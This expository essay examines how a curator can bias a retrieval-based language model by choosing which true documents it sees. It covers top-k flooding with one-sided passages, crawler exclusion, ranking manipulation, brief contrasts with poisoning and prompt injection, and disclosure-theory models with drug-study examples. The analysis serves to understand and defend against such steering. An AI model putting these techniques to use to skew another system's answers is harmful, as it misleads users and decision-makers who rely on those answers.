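# Steering an AI model's judgment by choosing which true documents it sees

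## How documents reach a model and what a curator can change

Selective disclosure means showing someone true evidence while withholding or crowding out the rest. Lawyers, sellers and lobbyists have long done this to people. It now works on language models too, because many of them look up documents before answering and judge from what they find, rather than relying on their training alone. Anyone who influences which documents a model finds also influences its judgment, and can do so without stating anything false.

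The *curator* is the party who influences which true documents the *reader* sees. The reader is the model, or sometimes the person, who judges from them. A curator need not be malicious; a firm that loads only its own manuals into a support chatbot is also a curator.

### From question to answer

The standard design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): a system fetches documents for a question and has a language model answer from them. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, describe the usual version. Software turns every passage in a collection into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes roughly what the passage is about. When a question arrives, the software turns that into a vector as well, and a component called the retriever scores each passage $d$ against the question $q$ by cosine similarity:

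$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

Here $E$ stands for the vector. A score near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The retriever keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring passages (the "top-k"). The system then puts those passages and the question into the model's context window, the text available to the model when it answers.

The number $k$ is usually small. Wu and Saxena used five, in line with common practice. By default, OpenAI's file-search tool splits files into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and passes at most 20 chunks to the model. The formula has no term for whether the passages are true or whether, together, they cover both sides of an issue. Five passages that all argue the same way can take all five places if each is close enough to the question.

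Search agents run this kind of lookup in a loop. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the agent reasons about the user's question and then either answers or writes a search query. A ranking system responds to the query with an ordered list of $k$ texts. These are added to everything the agent has read and reasoned so far, and the loop repeats. Repeated searches let the agent read more, but its context window still limits the total. The paper's test collection held 100,195 documents with an average length of 7,846 tokens. One of the two models had a context window of 131,072 tokens, enough for sixteen whole documents of average length, and the other's could hold twenty-five. Designers therefore shorten documents or give the agent passages.

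The agent's own queries also affect which documents it sees. Google's guide for website owners describes query fan-out, in which the model turns one question into several searches. For example, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds may lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The number of searches varies by product. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the analytics company Peec AI, using 5 million such queries from April 2026, counted 1.4 per prompt for Perplexity, 2.1 for ChatGPT and 6.8 for Grok. It also reports that ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved. These figures come from the marketing industry and from samples of uneven size, so the decimals deserve little weight, but the narrowing from retrieved pages to cited ones is hard to dispute.

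### Where a curator can act

A curator has the most control when they supply every document the model can search, as with a company's knowledge base. OpenAI's file-search tool, for example, searches files that someone uploaded beforehand, so the uploader decides what the model can find. Suppose a manufacturer builds an assistant for customers and uploads its own test reports but no independent ones. Every answer may be faithful to the files, but customers can't tell from an answer which documents were left out.

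Parties to a dispute also have some control over which documents a model sees. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a procedure for construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone. Both sides submit claims and evidence, then confirm that the AI has summarised their submissions correctly. The AI drafts an award with citations to the record, and a human arbitrator reviews it, revises it where necessary and issues it. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page now lists commercial cases as well. The confirmation step catches bad summaries, but it isn't designed to catch a party's decision not to file a document. The main protection against that is that the opposing party may have a copy and file it.

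No one supplies all the documents on the open web, but anyone can add to them. Wu and Saxena study a curator who can only add documents, and cannot alter the retriever or edit or delete existing entries. This is enough to change what the model sees, because it receives only the $k$ highest-scoring passages. If $k$ is five and three new passages score higher than all the existing ones, the model no longer sees three of the old five, though they remain in the collection. For example, a trade association could publish a dozen accurate articles on the benefits of its members' product, each written around a question that customers ask.

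An industry has formed around shaping web pages so that AI systems retrieve, cite or name them, a practice it calls generative engine optimisation. In its guide, Google is sceptical of many of the techniques on offer, and its spam policy forbids creating separate pages for every variation of a query when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. The rule applies based on the volume of pages and their purpose, so even accurate pages can break it, but a modest number of accurate pages that also serve visitors would be hard to fault.

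Some curators care less about their own pages than about somebody else's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the work of Terakeet, a reputation-management firm, for a client with mostly negative coverage over an association with Jeffrey Epstein. The firm created and posted favourable material meant to rank above that coverage, and aimed for at least 80% of the first 30 Google results to be favourable. That would leave six unfavourable results in thirty, and a reader who stops at the first five might meet none of them. The campaign targeted Google's ordinary results, but Google's AI features find their pages through the same core ranking systems, so a page that sinks for people probably sinks for the model too. (Whether all the favourable material was accurate is a separate matter. The method doesn't depend on it.)

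A publisher can also exclude its own pages from AI search features. Rijo notes that ChatGPT's search summaries include a site only if the site allows OpenAI's crawler. Google's AI features leave out pages with a tag that forbids snippets. A company could therefore keep an awkward report on its website for human visitors while keeping it out of these systems.

Finally, search engines, marketplaces and the people who configure retrieval can choose the order in which results appear. An online shop, for example, can list its own brand first while keeping every listing truthful. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared them with field data on human shoppers. The models searched more extensively than people do. They were still less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, though the effect was smaller than in humans, and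 they inspected listings in the middle least of all. More reasoning effort reduced the disadvantage of being in the middle.

Meng and colleagues' results show how much ranking can affect an agent's accuracy when nobody is trying to mislead it. One of their agents answered 57.2% of questions correctly with a plain keyword retriever, and 68.9% when a second model re-ranked the results. Worse ranking could presumably undo that gain of almost twelve points.

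### Why false documents and hidden instructions are different problems

Security researchers mostly worry about poisoning and prompt injection, rather than the selection of true documents. Poisoning means planting documents, usually false ones, in a collection so that they are retrieved and change the model's answers. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a page so that the model might follow them as if they came from its user.

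*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) uses a page that sells airline tickets to distinguish instructions from data. An order on the page to ignore cheaper competitors is an injected instruction, while a promise to refund 90% of the price later is only a statement, which may be a lie. One could add a third case, in which the page accurately lists the routes on which this seller is cheapest and omits the others. An agent that relies on this page may still overpay, even though the page contains no order or lie. Schlichtkrull's category of "attacks by content" includes omission and bias as well as lying, and defences that look for hidden commands miss all of them.

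Fact-checking works better against false documents than against true ones selected to steer a model. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models, current in 2025 or earlier, 60 fictional scenarios in which a search had turned up a misleading document, and asked whether to include it in a summary for the user. On average, the models included 88.6% of the documents. After Schlichtkrull added a sentence refuting the document and a critical note on its source, no model included more than 32%. Nobody can honestly write such a refutation of an accurate document. The note on the source might still help, since a drug's maker has a stake in the results even when its studies are sound.

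Wu and Saxena ran an automated fact-checker on the one-sided passages in their experiments and on ordinary ones. Of the sentences it could check, it marked 73% to 79% as supported in the one-sided passages and 63% in the ordinary ones. I would not conclude that one-sided writing is more accurate, because a checker that rejects more than a third of the checkable sentences in ordinary text is crude. But the result shows that filtering on such scores would remove the wrong passages.

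A better checker would not solve the problem either, because each document can be accurate while the set as a whole misrepresents the full range of documents that exist. To detect this, a checker would need information about the documents that were left out.

### Three kinds of harm

The clearest harm is a false belief about a fact. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to name the official winner of the Best Picture award. The agent retrieves a true statement about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and gives that film as its answer. Because the question has a right answer, researchers can measure the harm as lost accuracy.

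Disputed questions, such as whether a country should tighten its carbon regulations, have no agreed answer to check the model against. The harm is a one-sided answer, in which the model presents one camp's case as the state of the debate. Wu and Saxena measure this as a shift in stance, meaning the side of the question that a text supports. They compare the model's answer after the curator's additions with the answer it would have given before. They therefore don't have to define neutrality, but their baseline is the original collection, however lopsided it was.

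The remaining harm is a bad decision under uncertainty. This can happen when a model assigns the wrong probability to a claim and someone acts on that probability. The model can make this error without treating any false claim as true or favoring a side.

### Ten studies of one drug

Suppose there are ten independent studies of a drug, five positive and five negative. Each study has a 0.7 chance of coming out positive if the drug works and a 0.4 chance if it doesn't. Before seeing any of the studies, the reader gives the drug a 50% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 1.

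Bayes' rule says how far each study should move those odds. A positive study multiplies them by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and a negative one by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. With all ten studies the odds become

$$1.75^5 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.51$$

which is a posterior (the probability after taking the evidence into account) of about 34%. It falls below one half because a working drug should produce about seven positives in ten and a useless one about four, and five is closer to four.

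If a curator shows only the five positive studies and the reader treats them as all the evidence there is, the odds become $1.75^5 \approx 16.4$, and the posterior is about 94%. A curator with the opposite aim could show the same reader only the five negative studies and bring the posterior down to 3%. The whole gap comes from selection neglect, which means treating chosen evidence as if it were a representative sample. A sceptical reader who saw only the positive studies, but knew that ten existed and assumed the other five were negative, would be back at 34%.

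The curator can even afford some candour:

| Negative studies shown beside the five positive ones | Reader's posterior |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 5 | 34% |

A file with five favourable studies and two unfavourable ones looks reasonably balanced, and it still leaves the reader at 80%.

The manufacturer could upload only the five positive studies to a knowledge base, or it could leave all ten studies on the open web and make the positive ones rank highest for the obvious question. With $k$ at five, the model reads the same five either way, so no study has to be hidden. Adding pages can have a larger effect. If the manufacturer publishes two accurate write-ups of each positive study, and a reader with room for ten documents mistakes them for ten separate studies, the posterior passes 99%.

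Suppose a hospital should buy the drug only if it has at least a 60% chance of working. The hospital should decline based on all ten studies, but it buys because it sees only the curator's five. The drug will turn out to work about one time in three, but buying it was still a bad decision given the evidence that existed. Positive studies are also easy for the curator to find, because a drug that does nothing will produce five or more positive results in ten studies about 37% of the time by chance.

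## The seller who may stay silent but may not lie

The reader who reached 94% after seeing only the five positive studies could have asked what the manufacturer had left out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show that, under certain conditions, such suspicion leads a curator who can't lie to reveal everything, including what they would rather hide. Economists call this unraveling.

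### How silence unravels

Both papers describe a sale in which the seller corresponds to the curator and the buyer to the reader. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the buyer pays one dollar per point of expected quality. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost. The seller may also say nothing, but may not lie.

If every seller stayed silent, silence would tell the buyer nothing, and the buyer would pay $3, the average. A seller with a 5 can do better by proving it. But once the 5s speak up, a silent seller must have something between 1 and 4, so the buyer pays only $2.50 for an undisclosed product. Now the 4s have the most to gain from speaking, and the same reasoning continues down the scale:

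| Qualities still silent | Price after silence | Who gains most by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $3.00 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | $2.50 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | $2.00 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | $1.50 | 2 |
| 1 | $1.00 | nobody |

A seller with a 1 gets $1 either way, and the buyer learns the quality in every case. The buyer can go through all the steps in their head on first meeting the seller, and Grossman stresses that the argument doesn't depend on past experience between the two. It doesn't depend on competition either, so it applies to a monopolist with a new product.

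A seller can't hide low quality behind a vague statement any more than behind silence. Grossman imagines boxes that hold up to 100 apples. A seller who says "there are at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing must have an empty box.

Milgrom's version is closer to a file of documents. A salesman has $N$ pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He can report or conceal each piece but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by showing everything. The sceptical reader of the drug studies, who ended up at 34%, reasoned the same way, so the manufacturer gained nothing by hiding the negative studies.

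### What the argument needs

To correct for missing documents, the reader has to know what the curator wants. A manufacturer hides negative studies and a competitor hides positive ones, so a reader who finds a gap in the file but doesn't know which of them compiled it can't tell which way to adjust their judgment.

The reader also has to know that the evidence exists and that the curator has it. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom notes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which would be hard for any real buyer to do.

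Disclosure has to be free or nearly free. If proving quality cost more than a dollar, a seller with a 2 would rather pass for a 1 than pay. Uploading one more study costs a manufacturer almost nothing, so cost is a poor excuse for leaving it out of a knowledge base, unless the study would reveal something useful to competitors.

Finally, the reader has to draw the inference from silence, and the curator has to expect it. A curator who thinks readers will ignore a gap has no reason to fill it.

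### A curator who might have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding a bad one from a manager who has none.

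The quality scale shows how much protection this gives. Take 25 sellers, of whom five have no evidence about their product and can't prove that they have none. Their products average 3. The other 20 know their quality, with four sellers at each level. If the 1s and 2s among them stay silent, the silent group has 13 members and an average quality of

$$\frac{5\times 3 + 4\times 1 + 4\times 2}{13} \approx 2.08$$

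A seller with a 2 earns slightly more by staying silent than by speaking, but a seller with a 3 earns less, so unraveling stops at 3. If only one seller in ten lacked evidence, sellers with a 2 would speak too, but those with a 1 would still stay silent and get $1.71 for a product worth $1.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a general condition that covers this case. If disclosure is free, it reduces to

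$$q\,(\mathbb{E}[x]-\tau) = (1-q)\int_{-\infty}^{\tau}F(x)\,dx$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the curator has no evidence, $\mathbb{E}[x]$ is the average quality, and $F(x)$ is the share of products with quality at or below $x$. A curator with evidence discloses it if quality is above the threshold $\tau$. As $q$ shrinks to zero, $\tau$ falls to the lowest possible quality and full unraveling returns. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $q$ is 0.2, the threshold is about 0.31, so curators with evidence hide it for the worst 31% of products.

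The same doubt helps the drug's manufacturer. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that five studies took place or that ten did, and trusts the manufacturer to show every positive one. If the manufacturer shows five positive studies and nothing else, the full record could be five positives out of five or five out of ten. Weighing both possibilities, the reader ends up at 56%, well above the 34% that the full record supports. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) cites two older laboratory studies in which unraveling failed more often when the curator was less likely to have information, which fits this account.

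### Room for only five studies

A curator with ten studies may have an innocent reason for showing only five, such as a retriever that passes on only five passages. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, studied a curator who can prove some of what they know but not all of it. Milgrom had already considered a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the $N$ items. In the equilibrium he describes (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning), the salesman shows the $k$ most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown.

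With the ten studies, that assumption has surprisingly little force. The worst study on show is positive, and "no better than positive" rules out nothing. The reader can conclude only that at least five of the ten studies were positive. A working drug produces at least five positives 95.3% of the time, and a useless one does so 36.7% of the time, so the odds become

$$\frac{0.953}{0.367} \approx 2.6$$

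which is a posterior of about 72%. If the reader knew that the curator would have shown every positive study, five on show would mean exactly five, and the posterior would return to 34%.

The limit therefore raises the reader's estimate that this manufacturer's drug works by 38 percentage points, to 72%. The hospital needs 60%, so it buys a drug it should decline. The reader's reasoning is still sound, because across many drugs with ten studies each and five positive ones shown, 72% would work. Part of the loss falls on manufacturers with stronger results. Eight positive studies and two negative ones would bring a fully informed reader to 96%, but with room to show only five, that manufacturer also gets 72%.

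Suppose a curator with room for five studies shows four positives and one negative. The sceptical reader infers that the curator must have run out of positives, so exactly four of the ten studies are positive, and lowers their estimate to 13%. A reader with selection neglect treats the four out of five as representative and estimates 82%.

Fishman and Hagerty found that rules limiting the curator's discretion sometimes make disclosures more informative. Suppose the hospital needed to be 80% sure before buying. If the curator picked the best five studies to show, a sceptical hospital would be at most 72% sure, so it would never buy. If a rule made the curator show the first five studies, whatever their results, four positives would make the hospital 82% sure, which is enough for it to buy.

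### A pool of unknown size

The figure of 72% depends on the reader knowing that there were ten studies. With room for five and five positive studies on show, the posterior varies widely with the size of the pool:

| Studies in the pool | Sceptical reader's posterior |
|---|---|
| 5 | 94% |
| 7 | 87% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 15 | 56% |
| 20 | 51% |

On the open web, nobody tells the reader which row applies. A manufacturer with twenty studies would like the reader to believe it has only five. Milgrom suggested modelling the case where the buyer can't verify how many items the seller has, but left that for others.

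Choosing from a larger pool does not always leave the reader worse off, though the table might suggest it does. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows this by comparing a random sample of results with an equally large sample of the highest results from a bigger pool. In the simplest case, each result is the truth plus a random error, and the reader sees only one.

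If the errors follow a bell curve, selection helps the reader. The highest of ten results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the truth, but it varies less than a single random result, with a standard deviation of 0.59 instead of 1. A reader who knows it is the highest of ten can subtract 1.54 and get a more precise estimate than a single random result would give. Selection harms the reader if the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a fatter upper tail, because the highest of ten then varies more than a single result (1.24 instead of 1).

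The drug example behaves differently because its studies report only "positive" or "negative". Positive is the best possible result whether or not the drug works, so a curator with a large enough pool can always fill the five places with positive studies. Studies that reported the size of the effect would give a careful reader more information.

But a reader needs to know the pool size to make this correction. A reader who mistakes the best of ten results for an ordinary one will overestimate by 1.54 standard deviations. In the model, a researcher who cannot commit to holding results back discloses the whole pool, and unraveling returns. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment based on an earlier version of the model, had people play a researcher who could manipulate the sample and an evaluator who judged it. The researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but the evaluators deviated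 significantly from it, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment that used the scale from 1 to 5. The 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, each played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round a computer drew a number and showed it to the curator, who could either report it truthfully or skip. The reader then guessed the number. Readers earned more for accurate guesses, and curators earned more when readers guessed high. In theory, curators should report every number from 2 up, and readers should guess 1 when the curator skips.

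Curators reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. When a curator stayed silent, readers who got no feedback between rounds guessed about 2.25 on average, so curators gained by hiding a 2. The curators seem to have understood this. When the experimenters later asked them what readers had guessed after silence, their average estimates were between 2.1 and 2.3.

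Most individual readers appeared to be either fully naive or not naive at all. That matters because sceptical readers can't protect the naive ones. Suppose half the readers treat silence as no information and guess 3, while the other half know that only 1s and 2s stay silent and guess 1.5. The average guess after silence is then 2.25, which is higher than 2, so the curator keeps hiding the 2s. There are too few sceptics to make the curator better off disclosing them.

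Higher stakes didn't help readers. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten in a final task, readers still lost about the same share of their possible earnings. Experience as a curator didn't help much either. In one version, participants switched roles at random between rounds, and their guesses after silence were no lower than those of people who only played the reader. Apparently, people who hid their own 2s underestimated how likely others were to do the same.

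*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) tested whether a visible gap arouses more suspicion than complete silence. Curators had two numbers and could show readers both, one or neither. Seeing only one number gives a reader a strong hint that the hidden one is low. Curators expected readers to take the hint, and they disclosed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% in a version with a single number. But in both versions, readers' guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3, which is what someone who drew no inference would guess. Readers learned more in the two-number version only because curators overestimated them and so disclosed more.

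A curator who shows only the best item can also mislead the reader. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018) dealt each curator two cards with values from 1 to 9. The curator made a claim about both, which could be false, and revealed one. The reader had to decide whether the two added up to at least 11. If the revealed card is a 6 chosen at random, five of the nine possible values for the other card are high enough, so the reader should say yes. But if the 6 is the curator's higher card, the other can't exceed 6, and only three of the eleven possible hands reach 11. The reader should then say yes only to a 7 or higher.

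Curators almost always revealed their higher card, but readers did not respond in the best way and earned significantly less than the theory predicts. Readers who could choose which card to check earned about the same. However, *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) had curators choose verifiable evidence from a larger pool and confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

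People are also less suspicious when suspicion would lead them to an unpleasant conclusion. Hagenbach and Saucet ran 2,000 games in which curators made true but possibly vague statements about a rank. The rank was meaningless to some readers, while for others it reflected their own performance on an IQ test they had just taken. The experimenters also varied whether the curator wanted a high or a low guess, so the sceptical conclusion was flattering in some games and unflattering in others.

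Readers were significantly less sceptical when scepticism meant concluding that they had done badly on the test than when it meant concluding something about a meaningless rank. A flattering conclusion didn't make them more sceptical than a neutral one. Readers with higher test scores were generally better at drawing sceptical inferences. A patient who hopes a drug works is in much the same position as readers who faced an unflattering conclusion, since scepticism would mean concluding that the missing studies are unfavourable.

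People did become more sceptical when they repeatedly found out what silent players had hidden. In one version of their experiment, Jin and colleagues told both players the secret number after every round. The average guess after silence fell to 1.90, and in the last 15 rounds readers hardly overestimated at all. Participants learned much more slowly when they saw only totals for the whole group. Outside a laboratory, even group totals are hard to get. Jin and colleagues note that people buy houses and cars too rarely to learn, and that restaurant customers can't easily judge a kitchen's hygiene even after the meal. The hospital may eventually discover whether the drug works, but it may never learn how many negative studies the manufacturer withheld.

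## The prosecutor who designs the investigation

The seller in the unraveling argument already knows the product's quality and decides only whether to prove it. Many curators instead decide which tests to run, or how a system will pick documents, before anyone knows the results. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out how much such a curator can gain when the reader knows what the curator is doing and reasons correctly.

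### Sixty convictions from thirty guilty defendants

In their example, the curator is a prosecutor and the reader is a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows which investigation he chose, and the law requires him to report its full outcome.

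Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7.

Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and it clears the other 40. The judge knows that half of the incriminating reports concern guilty people, so she convicts whenever she reads one. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

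The judge reasons correctly, but the investigation does not make her verdicts more accurate. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without reading any of the evidence.

The prosecutor can't do better than this. If incriminating reports left the judge more than 50% sure, the prosecutor could let the investigation incriminate a few more innocent people and the judge would still convict. If the investigation cleared any guilty people, the prosecutor would lose convictions and gain nothing in return.

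### Why beliefs must average out

The judge's belief ends up at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. The average would match her starting belief in any investigation. If the defendants are grouped by the report they received, the correct posterior for each group is the share of its members who are guilty, so averaging over all 100 defendants gives back the 30% who are guilty. If the judge expected the report to make her more suspicious on average, she should already be more suspicious.

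Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that correct reasoning puts no other limit on the prosecutor. He can produce any spread of beliefs he likes, provided that they average to the prior (the belief before the evidence comes in). His problem therefore becomes

$$V(\mu_0)=\max_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}[\hat v(\mu)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau}[\mu]=\mu_0$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior, $\tau$ is a distribution over posteriors $\mu$, and $\hat v(\mu)$ is the curator's payoff when the reader holds belief $\mu$.

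To find the solution, we can plot the curator's payoff against the reader's belief and stretch a string tightly over the top of the plot. The string is called the concave envelope, and its height at the prior is the most the curator can get. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the string runs straight from a payoff of 0 at belief 0 to a payoff of 1 at belief 0.5. Between those points, its height at belief $\mu$ is $2\mu$, which gives 0.6 at a prior of 0.3. The best investigation produces the beliefs at the two ends of this stretch, 0 and 0.5.

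If the payoff curve bends downwards everywhere, the string lies on the curve, so the curator has nothing to gain from disclosure and should reveal nothing. If it bends upwards everywhere, the curator should reveal everything. The curator gains from partial disclosure when the reader would otherwise make a choice the curator doesn't want, and wouldn't change it in response to slightly worse news. The judge acquits at a 30% chance of guilt and would also acquit at 0%, so the prosecutor loses nothing by clearing 40 people.

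### Commitment in a retrieval system

The prosecutor has to choose an investigation before he knows its result, and the judge has to know which one he chose. Economists call this commitment. For a retrieval system, it would mean a ranking rule or an indexing policy that the operator fixes in advance, discloses, and can't override once the documents arrive.

The ten drug studies show how much such a rule helps the manufacturer. The hospital starts out 50% confident in the drug and buys if its confidence reaches 60%. If the hospital knows that the manufacturer's assistant always ranks positive studies first and passes on the top $k$, it reasons like the sceptical reader whose file had room for only five studies. That limit was fixed, but a manufacturer who can commit to a rule can choose $k$.

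| Studies passed on | Hospital's belief if all are positive | Share of all drugs it buys |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | 62% | 80% |
| 5 | 72% | 66% |
| 6 | 84% | 51% |
| 10 | over 99% | 51% |

The manufacturer should choose four. The hospital then buys 80% of drugs, and 38% of those it buys don't work. If it read every study, it would buy 51%. The theoretical maximum is five drugs in six (about 83%), which is the height of the string at 50% when the corner is at 60%.

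The rule works because the hospital takes four positive studies to mean that at least four of the ten were positive. If the manufacturer had picked the four after seeing all ten results, a sceptical hospital would assume that exactly four were positive and put the drug at 13%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give several real cases that come close to commitment. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone, a rating agency adopts a procedure for scoring hospitals, and a school adopts a coarse grading scale. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the prosecutor doesn't have to be bound to report the result. If the judge knows which investigation took place and the prosecutor can't falsify its result, the prosecutor may conceal whatever he likes and the outcomes stay the same.

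Most curators in a retrieval system make no such commitment. A manufacturer has usually read its files before uploading them to a knowledge base. A trade association decides which articles to publish after it knows which facts help its members. A search company does fix a ranking rule, but it can change the rule next week and keeps much of it secret. Even if a curator sticks firmly to a rule, a language model typically receives the top passages with no explanation of how the system chose them, so it can't take the rule into account when it interprets them.

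Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a curator with commitment does at least as well as one without it, as long as the reader is rational. So no prosecutor could get the judge in their example to convict more than 60% of the time.

### Follow-up studies that nobody else can see

A company can commit to one study and still run others. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) gives the example of drug makers, who register some trials in advance but may run more after a drug's approval. The law requires them to report all results, but the paper cites a count of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019, and results were reported within the required year for 40.9% of them.

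In their model, the curator first runs a public experiment. The curator can then run further experiments in private, up to a maximum that only the curator knows, and show the reader any subset of the results.

The main example has a reader with three possible responses, such as a buyer who orders nothing if the chance that a product is good is below 1/3, two units if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three units above that. If the prior is 25%, the best public experiment raises the buyer's estimate to exactly 1/3 three times in four and lowers it to zero otherwise, for an average order of 1.5 units. Revealing the truth every time would yield an average of only 0.75.

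But when a buyer thinks the product has a 1/3 chance of being good, the seller is tempted to run a further, conclusive test in private. If the product is good, the seller shows the result and sells three units instead of two. If not, the seller hides the result and hopes to still sell two. A buyer who suspects this will treat silence as bad news, lower their estimate below 1/3 and order nothing. Dai and colleagues show that if the seller has an even chance of being able to run one such test, no equilibrium gives the seller the full 1.5.

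They call a belief "credible" if the curator couldn't gain by revealing the truth to a reader who holds it. When a better state of the world always leads the reader to a response the curator prefers, as it does here, two results follow:

- If the best public experiment produces only credible beliefs, some equilibrium gives the curator the full commitment payoff, whatever the reader thinks about hidden experiments.
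- If it produces a belief that isn't credible, the curator falls short in every equilibrium for some range of reader uncertainty about how many experiments the curator can run.

The prosecutor passes this test because the judge already convicts when 50% confident of guilt, so further proof would gain the prosecutor nothing. The manufacturer selling to the hospital is in the same position once the hospital is 60% confident. A manufacturer whose sales keep growing as doctors become more confident looks more like the seller with three possible orders, and has more to lose from being suspected of hiding trials.

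The reader's uncertainty about the number of hidden experiments hurts the curator. If the reader knows that the curator can run at most three, the curator can run three meaningless ones and show all of them to prove that nothing is missing. Dai and colleagues prove that if the reader is almost sure of the number, the curator gets close to the full payoff in some equilibrium. If the reader thinks any number is possible, there is an equilibrium in which the curator reveals the truth at the start.

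So a curator's freedom to run secret studies can help a suspicious reader. The same freedom helped the manufacturer with a pool of unknown size, because the reader didn't know how many studies existed and nobody could run a conclusive one.

### A judge with a witness of her own

If the judge is exactly 50% sure of guilt, even weak evidence of innocence would change her mind. Suppose she has a witness whom the prosecutor can't see and who is right 60% of the time. If the prosecutor keeps his old investigation, the judge will convict only when both the report and the witness point to guilt, which happens for 30% of defendants, half as many as before.

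The prosecutor can adjust if he knows roughly how good the witness is. His incriminating reports must leave the judge 60% sure of guilt, so that she still convicts if a hint of innocence from the witness lowers that to 50%. He can therefore incriminate only 20 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, and she convicts 50 defendants out of 100 instead of 60. Her verdicts are now right 80% of the time. The improvement comes entirely from the prosecutor's need to guard against the witness, who never changes a verdict. Without the prosecutor's reports, the witness would have been no use to her, because at a prior of 30% she would acquit whatever the witness said.

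Kamenica and Gentzkow's method covers such cases. The curator averages the payoff over what the reader might privately know, which smooths the curve, and then stretches the string as before.

A curator who doesn't know the reader's other sources may be able to infer them. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, Vurankaya and Topcu (2026) imagine a shopping platform whose customers also consult a review site the platform can't see. The platform announces a disclosure rule for each customer and observes only whether the customer buys. By varying the rule to move customers' beliefs gradually from one extreme to the other, it can find the points where the share of buyers jumps. Each jump reveals one kind of review and how often customers see it.

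The platform then settles on the best rule for those reviews. The total loss from learning grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ customers. The average loss per customer therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about sixteen times as many customers. The proof assumes that the review site behaves in a fixed way, and computing the final rule may take impractically long. Still, if a curator can watch a reader make thousands of similar decisions, the reader can't count on the secrecy of its other sources for long.

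### A reader who takes the file at face value

In a review of this theory, Kamenica (2019) restricts it to decision-makers who understand how the information came about. The rule that beliefs average to the prior protects only those readers. Dai and colleagues use "naive belief" to mean what a reader would conclude if they assumed the curator had shown everything. A curator can raise that belief almost every time.

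Take a drug that doesn't work, with ten studies that each have a 0.4 chance of coming out positive. The chance that at least three do is

$$1-0.006-0.040-0.121\approx 0.83$$

where the subtracted terms are the chances of none, one and two. The manufacturer shows three positive studies and nothing else. Each multiplies a naive reader's odds by 1.75, and $1.75^3\approx 5.4$, so the reader goes from 50% to about 84%. A naive hospital would therefore buy the useless drug 83% of the time.

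Nearly every working drug has three positive studies as well. If half of drugs work, 92% of all drugs have the three studies the curator needs. The naive reader's average belief that a drug works then rises from 50% to at least 77% after reading, whereas a correct reasoner's average would stay at 50%.

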